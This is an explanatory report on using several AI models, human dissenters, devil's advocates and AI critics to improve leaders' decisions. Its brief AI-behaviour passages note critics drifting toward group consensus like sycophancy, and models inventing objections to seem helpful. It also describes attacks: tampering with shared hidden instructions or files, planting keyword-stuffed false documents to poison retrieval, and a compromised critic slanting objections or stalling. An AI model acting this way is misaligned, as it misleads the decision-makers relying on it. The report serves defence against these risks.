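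Models from different companies can also share a weak point inside the leader's own organisation. A ministry's chatbot might send each question to two providers but attach the same hidden instructions and the same file to both. An adversary who altered the instructions or the file could influence both answers without touching the models. If another model summarises the answers, an adversary who tampered with it could distort the summary even when both answers were sound.

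### How to make the opinions more independent

The most useful step against a poisoned source is to give the models different material to read. For instance, one could use only the ministry's own files, another could use official statistics, and a third could search the web. Staff would still have to check where the documents came from, because three newspaper articles may all repeat one press release.

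*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested divided evidence without an adversary. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, forecast 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. All three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also read its own share of the rest. The copies then read each other's forecasts and reasons and forecast again.

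Dividing the evidence among the copies helped only modestly. The combined forecast was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% when every copy had read everything, a difference of about eight questions. Sharing reasons mattered more, since accuracy fell to 70.4% when the copies exchanged forecasts without reasons.

This design would need to change if someone might plant a false document. It gives all three copies the documents that best match the question, so an adversary could get a false document to all of them by filling it with the right keywords. It would be safer to share a document with all three only if staff have checked its origin, and to give each unverified document to just one.

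Asking each model without showing it the others' answers keeps one model's error from spreading to the rest. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models take turns recommending songs after reading the lyrics. When the copies could see how many recommendations each song already had, the choices of all 13 models shifted away from their independent ones. For most models, a song's later popularity was better predicted by the first 30 copies' choices than by its appeal to copies that chose independently.

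The size of the effect is a poor guide to how much models would drift when giving policy advice, because models designed to reason before answering drifted less and song recommendations have no right answer. But blind questioning takes almost no effort. Staff can start a new conversation with each model, send the same neutral question and leave out the leader's preference and the other models' replies. The models can compare reasons afterwards, as they did in the Polymarket experiment.

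Rewording the question does not seem to produce an extra opinion. When Kohli rephrased the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still worth about 2.2 opinions. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

Asking the same question with different framings is more useful for exposing sycophancy. An aide could ask one model why the company should close a plant and, in a separate conversation, why it should keep the plant open. If each recommendation matches the wording of its question, the leader can tell that the wording produced it. A team can also assign a model to argue against the favoured option, a separate practice with its own evidence.

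A human expert may add more independence than another leading model. Suppose two models' errors correlate at 0.56, and an expert's errors correlate with each model's at 0.2 (a figure chosen for illustration). The two models are worth about 1.3 independent opinions. Adding a third similar model raises the total to 1.4, while adding the expert instead raises it to 1.8. This rough calculation assumes the expert is about as accurate as the models.

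Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew people's answers at random from a pool, which may make them look more independent than the answers of colleagues who talk every day.

People and models can also share biases. In Spiro's study, human forecasts made before ChatGPT's launch erred in much the same pattern across subjects as the models' forecasts did, although the comparison covered only five subjects. But an expert can call a supplier or visit the plant and learn something no model has read. That advantage disappears if the expert just asks one of the same chatbots, so it is worth asking how they reached their answer.

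### What disagreement can tell a leader

Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a question is hard. In Kohli's main test, the nine models' majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not. A team with limited time could start by checking the answers where its models disagree. Unanimous answers to important questions still need checking, since about one in eleven was wrong even without an adversary.

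Disagreement between models is weak evidence that someone has tampered with one of them. Suppose tampering affects one question in 100, and the models otherwise disagree 8% of the time, as in the second row of the previous table. Only about one disagreement in ten would then come from tampering. Agreement doesn't rule out a poisoned source either, because a source that misled all the models would make them agree.

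Models can also disagree when none of them has a fact wrong. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test in which eight models advised on a colleague who might be impaired in a responsible job. Mistral's model never recommended a formal report in the main test, even when patients or passengers might be at risk. Google's Gemini moved quickly towards formal action as the danger increased. When the researchers switched Mistral's model to a mode that reasons before answering, it recommended immediate escalation in an aviation case. A leader who asked only one of these models would have received advice shaped by its default attitude to risk, without knowing that another model or setting would have advised differently.

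Staff can first ask each model the same question again in a new conversation. If one model's two answers differ as much as the two models' answers differ from each other, the original disagreement may be little more than chance. If the models still disagree, staff can ask both for the facts, sources and assumptions behind their recommendations.

Suppose one model advises a transport minister to build a bridge and another advises a tunnel. If they give different construction costs, an engineer can find out which figure is right. If they agree on the costs and risks but one gives more weight to the view across the river, they differ on priorities, and asking a third model cannot settle that choice for the minister.

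## Assigned devil's advocates and genuine dissent

When everyone on a team favours the option in an AI briefing, the team can assign one member to be a devil's advocate and argue against it, whatever that member believes. In most experiments, teams with an assigned critic produced better plans than teams with no organised criticism. Authentic dissent, from someone who actually holds the opposing view, usually helped more.

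The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began looking for everything negative about each candidate for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that the Church dropped the position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but he clearly believed it.

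### How the two methods work

Suppose an AI briefing recommends that a company move all its production into one of its two plants. The recommendation assumes that demand will stay flat, that most of the skilled workers will relocate, and that the remaining plant can get enough electricity. Devil's advocacy would work roughly as follows.

1. One subgroup writes down the plan, with the assumptions and facts behind it.
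2. A second subgroup, or a single critic, attacks the assumptions and the reasoning but does not have to suggest anything better.
3. The first subgroup revises the plan and presents it again, and the critics respond, until both sides can accept the result.

Dialectical inquiry begins the same way, but the second subgroup builds a rival plan.

1. The second subgroup reverses the assumptions. Demand will grow, few workers will move, and the electricity supply will fall short.
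2. It works out the best plan for those conditions, which might be to keep both plants and modernise the older one.
3. Each subgroup argues for its plan in front of the whole team.
4. The team agrees on the assumptions it finds most believable and makes a plan from them, which may differ from both of the originals.

The management scholar Cosier said the fundamental difference between the methods is whether they require an alternative course of action. He also suggested that devil's advocacy alone might give a team the benefits of examining its assumptions.

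A rival plan seems particularly useful against a slanted briefing, because it gives the team something to compare the recommendation with. But both methods begin with the briefing's assumptions. If the briefing leaves out that the company's largest customer is close to bankruptcy, reversing its assumptions will not reveal this. Someone still has to read the original documents or call the customer.

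### What assigned critics do for a plan

Researchers have studied devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since 1969, mostly to find out which works better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that the answer depended on the type of research. Case and field studies, mostly of practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, and they are better evidence of cause and effect.

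The management scholar Charles Schwenk published two meta-analyses of the experiments. In the first, *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), he pooled a disputed set of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the second, published in 1990, as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

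Many of these experiments compared the critic with an "expert" approach, in which people decide from analyses and proposals prepared by staff. This is close to what happens when a leadership team reads an AI briefing and nobody is assigned to criticise it. Other experiments used a harder comparison, with groups that discussed the problem freely and tried to reach consensus.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

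In a follow-up, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers working on strategic planning, who were closer to leaders than the earlier participants. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, and did equally well. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more but accepted the final decision less. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably. A team that drops devil's advocacy because it disliked the first attempt may therefore be giving up too early.

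Lower acceptance is a problem if the people who must carry out a decision are half-hearted about it. But it may be partly justified, since members who have just heard the best objections to a plan have reason to be less sure of it.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either method of structured argument produced better recommendations than their average member had produced alone, but consensus groups did not. Structured argument seems to have led to better decisions by helping groups use their members' existing abilities.

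Later experiments have produced conflicting results on which method is better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, found no significant difference between either method and unstructured discussion. With only 12 groups, four per approach, that experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

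Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks used in the studies. Schweiger and Finger (1984) warned in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* that the prediction task in much of the early research could bias the comparison.

The gains may also be small when the team is estimating a number. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which groups of five students forecast a shop's sales. Some groups listed all the reasons their average estimate might be too high or too low, a light version of dialectical inquiry. This reduced the forecast error by 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for ordinary discussion and 2.3% for the Delphi method. These differences are too small to justify spending an afternoon on structured argument about a sales forecast.

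### What changes when people know the critic is acting

Nemeth suspected that an assigned critic could not replace a sincere one and tested this in two experiments. In the first, people in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed an injury claim by computer. They all favoured compensation below $150,000. The messages they saw from the rest of their group were scripted. In some groups, everyone seemed to agree. In others, one member seemed to argue for a much larger sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

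Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the authentic-dissenter group did. Nemeth calls this strengthening of an existing view cognitive bolstering.

The second experiment tested whether a more sincere devil's advocate would do better. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of assigned critic: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

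People who had faced the authentic dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any kind of devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate believed the argument and colleagues knew it. That devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter used the same script, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to play the role.

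Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone playing a role differently, partly because there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind. Critics may also try less hard outside the laboratory, where they have no script. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that assigned critics have little to gain by pressing an unpopular case and often don't press it.

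If a chair knows that one director doubts the plan, appointing that director as devil's advocate may lead everyone else to treat a real objection as a performance. It would probably be better to ask the director, "What do you think is wrong with this?"

### Real disagreement and the search for evidence

Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens found that the more members of a group had chosen the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. They replicated the result with managers. A team that already likes an AI recommendation might therefore ask staff for material that confirms it.

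In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested both kinds of dissent against this tendency. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had chosen the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Genuine dissent was better than a devil's advocate at preventing a one-sided search for information, apparently because it made the groups less confident. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* that a devil's advocate also reduced the bias, but by less than genuine dissent.

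Genuine dissent and an assigned devil's advocate may also work together. Groups often keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* that this tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement among members and a devil's advocate.

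A more balanced search does not guarantee a better decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured decisions directly. Groups of three students had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. The experimenters first recorded each student's preference, then used these preferences to form the groups.

| Members before the discussion | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
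|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Had all the facts from the start | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. A lone dissenter was enough, since groups whose three members each favoured a different candidate chose no better than groups split two to one.

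The difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant if just one more of the 28 groups in the first row had chosen correctly. The statistical evidence for the rise to 62% is much stronger, although the experimenters could not randomly assign people to favour the best candidate.

These results allow a rough estimate of the harm a shared AI briefing could do by leading members to agree on a wrong option before they speak. The researchers gave the same partial information to a separate set of students, whose preferences varied enough that three chosen at random would all favour the same wrong candidate only about 8% of the time. At the success rates in the table, groups formed at random would choose correctly about 35% of the time. If everyone first read a briefing that recommended a wrong candidate, and 80% adopted its recommendation, about 65% of groups would start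 out agreeing on the same wrong candidate, and the overall success rate would fall to about 16%. The 80% is only an illustration, and a briefing that recommended the right candidate would help.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Assigned critics seem valuable in Schweiger's experiments and almost useless in Nemeth's, largely because the experiments made different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that used a structured argument with groups that did not, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an assigned critic with an authentic dissenter. A devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. Nemeth describes the bolstering result as a comparison with authentic dissent too, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent at all.

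They also measured different things. Schweiger's groups had to produce a strategic recommendation, which the researchers judged for quality. Nemeth counted people's thoughts and rated the solutions they suggested after the discussion, but did not test whether groups made better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. Nemeth's measures may matter most to a company looking for new products, while Schweiger's are more relevant to a board deciding whether to approve a merger.

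The critics' methods also differed. Schweiger's procedures required groups to write down their assumptions and revise their plans, which could improve a decision whether or not anyone found the critic sincere. In the 1984 experiment *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the criticism in writing or on videotape, so they could judge the objections without wondering whether a colleague meant them. Someone playing the critic in a meeting offers neither advantage unless the team adds a written procedure.

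The investment firm Finchwood Capital uses writing in a more demanding way. After choosing a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it, Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. This is an expert's opinion of one firm's routine rather than a measurement of its effect on returns.

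The experiments did not test what happens when the critic attacks a good plan. The student groups whose members agreed had all chosen a wrong candidate, so dissent could hardly have made their decisions worse. With an accurate AI briefing, many teams would start with the right answer, and a persuasive critic could talk them out of it. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### When an assigned critic is likely to help

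An assigned critic probably needs real authority. If the chair thanks the critic and moves straight to the vote, the exercise changes nothing, though members may feel they have considered the objections. A stronger rule would let the critic delay the vote until the plan's supporters have answered each objection in writing. Researchers do not seem to have tested such powers, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments leave out leadership altogether.

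The critic also needs information. An advocate who has only the AI briefing can question its logic but can't discover what it omits, so the role should come with the original documents, the question that staff put to the AI system, and permission to call people outside the team. Some indirect evidence supports this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which a dissenting minority with all the facts helped groups find the best option. But these dissenters favoured that option themselves and were not assigned critics, and better information may simply have made them more persuasive.

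The evidence on leaders who have already taken a side is somewhat stronger. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups searched for information more one-sidedly under a directive leader. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which groups decided better under a leader who invited participation than under a directive one when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option. A chief executive who has read a manipulated briefing in private is in the same position as that leader. These studies did not test whether a devil's advocate could undo the damage after a leader had announced a preference, so it seems safer for the leader to speak last.

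Protection for the dissenter is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory, because a student risks nothing by annoying two strangers. In another hidden-profile experiment, groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions, but such a norm doesn't guarantee that no one will lose a promotion for objecting. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) reports that conflict in real top management teams had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how far members agreed with and accepted them. Leaders therefore have some reason to find dissent unpleasant even when it is useful.

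An assigned role gives critics some protection, because they can say they were doing their job. But Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the same excuse makes them less effective. Rotating the role would spread the social risk across the team, but it would not make the objections more sincere.

A team may not need to choose a critic if members write down their views before reading the AI briefing. The chair can then see who disagrees and ask those members to explain their reasons before anyone defends the recommendation. If all the written views agree, the chair could ask for the opinion of someone with different knowledge who has not read the briefing, such as the manager of a plant the team is considering closing. An assigned devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback when the team can't find anyone who disagrees.

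## AI systems as devil's advocates

If nobody on a team disagrees with a plan, the team can ask an AI system to argue against it. In the few experiments so far, AI critics made groups talk longer and left junior members more satisfied. There is much less evidence that they improved decisions, and the one experiment that measured reliance on wrong AI advice found no significant reduction.

### How an AI critic works

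An AI critic is usually an ordinary language model instructed to object. Its designers decide what input it gets, when it responds, who receives its objections and what it criticizes.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI critic for group chats. One component reads the discussion and summarises the view most members seem to hold. Another acknowledges that view and challenges it, usually with a question. A third compares the new objection with earlier ones to avoid repetition. The critic posts about every eight messages, which gives each member of a four-person group time to make a point and answer someone else's. A member who is afraid to disagree openly can also write to the system privately, and it will reword the message and post it as its own opinion.

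Raising objections at a fixed interval is simple, but an objection may come at a bad moment. Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that offered objections, summaries and nudges, and it spoke only when a model scored the expected benefit of speaking above 70 out of 100.

An AI devil's advocate can argue against either the majority's view or another AI system's recommendation. The two targets are the same when the group agrees with its AI adviser. But if the group is about to reject a manipulated recommendation, a devil's advocate that opposes the majority will argue for accepting it.

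### The first controlled test

An earlier experiment found that groups relied on AI more than individuals did. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested whether a critic could help. They put 350 people into 120 groups, mostly of three, and gave each group the profiles of eight real American defendants. Members first predicted alone whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. Each correct group decision earned a 40-cent bonus.

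The researchers had trained RiskComp on records that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included no such defendants, so participants could not see this weakness beforehand.

Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four critics built on GPT-3.5. The critic attacked either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first view, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the discussion. The interactive version checked each new message. If the message analysed the case and supported the view under attack, the critic challenged the member's reasoning in a sentence or two.

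Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by at most about seven percentage points. This result is fragile because, even if none of the four designs had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance is close to one in five.

The improvement also came mainly on the kinds of defendants represented in RiskComp's training data, and the critics did not reliably help with those missing from it. No design significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. One critic generated the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but nobody in the group had the information to answer it. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a critic might do better if it had information about the other system's training data. For a board, that would mean giving the critic the adviser's sources and instructions as well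 as its conclusion.

Critics that argued against the majority did not significantly change accuracy. Some participants lost patience when a critic repeated itself or kept asking about facts the profiles did not contain.

The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Members' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the critic helped, as it is with human devil's advocates.

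### AI dissent in groups with seniors and juniors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI critic in groups where one member had a financial reason not to disagree. They put 48 Koreans into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random, to make business decisions such as which employee to promote. The instructions encouraged the seniors to make a safe choice and the junior to make a bold one. The seniors were also supposed to decide whether the junior received a bonus worth a quarter of the full payment, but everyone was eventually paid the same.

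Each group did one task without AI and another in which GPT-4o objected to the majority's view. With GPT-4o, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Their sense that they could safely disagree rose slightly, but that change could be due to chance. One senior found GPT-4o's objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them.

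Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report on 96 people in 24 groups. These seem to include the original 48, because the juniors' ratings with AI counterarguments match and some of the quotations are the same, so the larger study does not independently confirm the first result. It adds a test of relayed messages, in which the junior could write privately to the AI. The AI reworded the junior's views and mixed them with its own objections so that the seniors could not tell them apart.

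| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying juniors' views through the AI was supposed to protect the juniors, but it made them feel less safe. They had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI. Instead, some seniors dismissed the messages because a machine had written them, and the juniors had to watch the group ignore their opinions without being able to claim them. Some juniors also disliked the formal wording or the wait before their message appeared. The evidence is thin, since only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI.

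Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, which suggests that a friendlier atmosphere gave the juniors little extra influence. The tasks had no correct answer, so this figure doesn't show whether the groups decided badly.

Lee and colleagues would still consider relaying messages where open dissent could bring severe punishment. They suggest letting the sender edit the text and choose when to post it. Labeling the message as an unnamed member's view might make colleagues take it more seriously. On a board of six, though, the opinion itself may reveal who wrote it.

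### Newer evidence on public projects and managers

Han and Martelaro (2026) used a task closer to government work in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students simply reviewed their work. Others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. A third group faced an AI critic, built on GPT-4.1, that followed similar steps.

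The critic read the students' notes and listened to them think aloud. It posted four objections, each from the point of view of someone affected by the design. The students marked the useful ones and could indicate which decisions they considered settled. The critic then posted four more objections.

Both the written steps and the critic led students to reconsider and improve their proposals more than an unguided review did. Students with the critic also generated and discarded more ideas than those with the written steps. These results are based on idea counts and self-ratings, so they don't show which website would have served residents best. But they suggest that a team could get some of the benefit from a page of good questions, which no outsider can manipulate during the meeting.

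In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. ChatGPT was not acting as a critic, and luck may have favoured one group because everyone forecast the same share. Still, the result is a reason to compare an AI critic with a conversation between colleagues, as well as with no help at all.

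*Beyond the Recommender* (2026) proposes that an AI challenger would improve decisions by making managers think through more information, though this would take extra mental effort. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI critic with a real board or cabinet.

### Arguments for and against an AI dissenter

The best argument for using an AI system as a critic is that it can object without social or professional consequences. A colleague who objects to the chief executive's plan may suffer for it later, and even an assigned devil's advocate can become disliked. TechTarget notes that employees don't always tell senior executives their concerns. A chief executive can ask an AI system for objections at any hour, before telling anyone which option they prefer, and can then change their mind without embarrassment. The team can also put every proposal through the same process, so nobody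 needs to take an objection as a personal attack.

The same lack of risk makes an AI system's objection less informative. When a finance director risks a promotion by opposing a merger, colleagues learn that the concern is serious. An AI system will produce three objections to anything on request. Colleagues can also ignore it without embarrassment, because it won't be upset or resign, and it won't raise the matter again unless someone asks it to.

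An AI devil's advocate may also give way too easily. Seniors in the Korean groups noticed that the AI's position sometimes shifted with the group's consensus, which resembles sycophancy. One precaution is to collect the AI's objections in writing before the meeting, so that nobody can persuade it to drop them. But only one design improved accuracy in Chiang's experiment, and it was interactive. A compromise is to send each objection and the board's reply to the model in a new conversation, without saying who wrote either, and ask whether the reply answers the objection.

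An AI critic cannot have noticed that the plant manager looked worried last week. Team members may also leave objections to the AI instead of raising their own. One senior participant in the Korean study thought the junior participant had instead spoken more freely because the AI seemed to be an ally. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is more common in working teams.

On this evidence, an AI critic is best suited to finding gaps in a written plan. It should not replace a colleague who disagrees.

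### Does the research on role-played dissent apply to AI?

Nemeth found that assigned devil's advocates stimulated less thinking than sincere dissenters. An AI critic might have the same disadvantage, since everyone knows someone told it to object. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer genuine opposing views, but their instructions fixed its side in advance. They suggest that a lack of authenticity may explain why their critics of the majority had so little effect, though the weakness of their model, GPT-3.5, could explain it equally well.

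The disadvantage may also be smaller with an AI critic. When a colleague plays a role, others may wonder what that person really thinks. With an AI critic, they may just judge the argument, as they can with written criticism. In the Korean study's interviews, however, several participants said they might have paid more attention if a person had written the messages. But people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour.

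An experiment could settle this by giving groups the same objections from four apparent sources:

- a colleague who disagrees
- a colleague assigned to disagree
- an AI system told to disagree
- an AI system that recommended against the plan when asked a neutral question

The last of these is the closest AI equivalent of authentic dissent. A team can already look for it by asking several models a neutral question and reading the reasons given in any answers that recommend against the plan.

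The groups should work on hidden profiles, so that the researchers can count correct decisions. Half of the groups should begin with a good recommendation, because a critic that talks people out of good plans does harm. The researchers would need about 170 groups for each source, or roughly 500 people in groups of three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 35% to 50%. *Beyond Black Boxes* tests an AI system for business strategy in a randomised experiment with 976 managers, so comparing two of the sources with real managers is feasible.

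### How a critic can make decisions worse

A critic that always objects will object to good plans as well as bad ones. Its value depends on whether its objections are more persuasive when the plan is bad. Suppose a board must approve or reject 100 proposals, and an AI adviser recommends the right answer for a share *a* of them. The critic persuades the board to abandon a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. It improves the board's decisions only if

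(1 − *a*) × *h* > *a* × *f*

The table assumes that *f* is 10%. It also assumes that *h* is 50%, except in the last row, where the critic has many of the same blind spots as the adviser and *h* is only 20%.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations abandoned | Right recommendations abandoned | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right 56% of the time | 22 | 6 | +16 |
| Adviser right 80% of the time | 10 | 8 | +2 |
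| Adviser right 90% of the time | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Adviser right 80% of the time, critic shares its blind spots | 4 | 8 | −4 |

RiskComp was right on about 56% of the experiment's main cases, so a critic had many mistakes to find. Chiang's positive result may therefore not apply to a board with a much more accurate adviser.

The board can improve these odds by treating an objection as a reason to check something rather than to abandon the plan. It can also let the critic report that it found no serious problem. Any objection is then a little more informative, although a model may still invent one to be helpful.

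### Slanted critics and critics from the same provider

The danger in the last row of the table is greater when the critic and the adviser come from the same provider, because their errors tend to be correlated. If both have learned the same false claim about a market, the critic won't flag it, and the board may wrongly conclude that the claim has survived a challenge. A critic from another provider that uses its own sources is a better choice.

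An adversary who controls the AI critic can favour one option without praising it, by having the critic object more strongly to the others. Suppose a ministry is choosing among three companies to run a data centre, and the critic raises serious objections to two and mild ones to the third. If every objection is true, fact-checking will not expose the slant. If the adversary would benefit from delay, the critic can keep raising plausible questions that take a month to answer.

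The ministry can reduce this risk by asking for the same number of objections to every option, including doing nothing. Staff can also run a swap test by exchanging the companies' names between the bids. Limiting the number of objections makes endless delay harder. Most importantly, the critic should have no veto, and a second critic or a human expert should examine any objection that would eliminate the leading option.

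### A board decision with an AI critic

Suppose a food company now buys its cartons from two suppliers. An AI briefing recommends a five-year contract with just one of them, which would save 6 million euros a year. The directors have already written down their own views. The company secretary gives an AI system from another provider the briefing, the draft contract and last year's purchasing records, but not the chief executive's opinion. The instruction reads:

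> Give up to three reasons why signing this contract could be a mistake. For each, cite the document or name the missing fact it depends on, estimate the effect in euros, and suggest a check staff could complete within a week. Then do the same for keeping both suppliers. If you find no serious objection to an option, say so. Do not recommend either option.

The objection "Relying on one supplier may expose the company to disruption" is weak because it applies to every contract with a single supplier and gives the directors nothing to check. They will probably acknowledge it and move on.

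A useful objection would be that the saving depends on the company buying 400 million cartons a year, but it bought 340 million last year, and the contract charges 3 cents for every carton short of 400 million.

The directors can test this one. The saving is 6 million euros on 400 million cartons, or 1.5 cents each. At last year's volume of 340 million cartons, the saving would be 5.1 million euros, and the charge for the 60 million carton shortfall would be 1.8 million, leaving 3.3 million. Below about 267 million cartons, the contract would cost more than it saves.

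The critic can't know whether sales will fall that far, but the sales director might. The company's largest customer accounts for 90 million cartons a year, and its agreement ends in the second year of the contract. Without that customer, the company would buy 250 million cartons and lose 750,000 euros a year on the deal.

The board must then reply in writing before it votes. Manivannan (2026), in *BoardroomAI*, a design for AI-assisted meetings that has so far had only synthetic tests, offers a useful set of responses. The board can answer an objection, accept it as a remaining risk, reject it with a reason or defer it. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short reply from every member, because groups otherwise tend to let the AI's points disappear. Here each director could write a line, and the secretary could combine them into the board's reply:

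> We accept this objection. At last year's volume the saving is 3.3 million euros, not 6 million, and we could lose money if our largest customer leaves. We will sign only if the supplier lowers the minimum to 250 million cartons. The finance director will report on the negotiations by 18 March. If the supplier refuses, we will keep both suppliers.

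## Red teams, premortems and structured analysis

A red team is a separate group with its own staff, time, access to information and reporting line, whereas a devil's advocate usually works from the same papers as everyone else in the meeting. Most of the evidence for red teams comes from handbooks and people who have served on them. Researchers have done more to test two techniques that red teams use, the premortem and the analysis of competing hypotheses.

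### Setting up a red team

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), red teaming begins with a sponsor, who sets the question, gives the team its authority and must be prepared to act on its findings. The ministry prefers a team formed for one project to a standing team. It suggests mixing subject experts with good analysts who don't know the topic, and considers six members ideal. A team of fewer than four lacks variety, and individuals contribute less in a team of more than eight. The team leader obtains the documents, chooses the techniques and reports to the sponsor.

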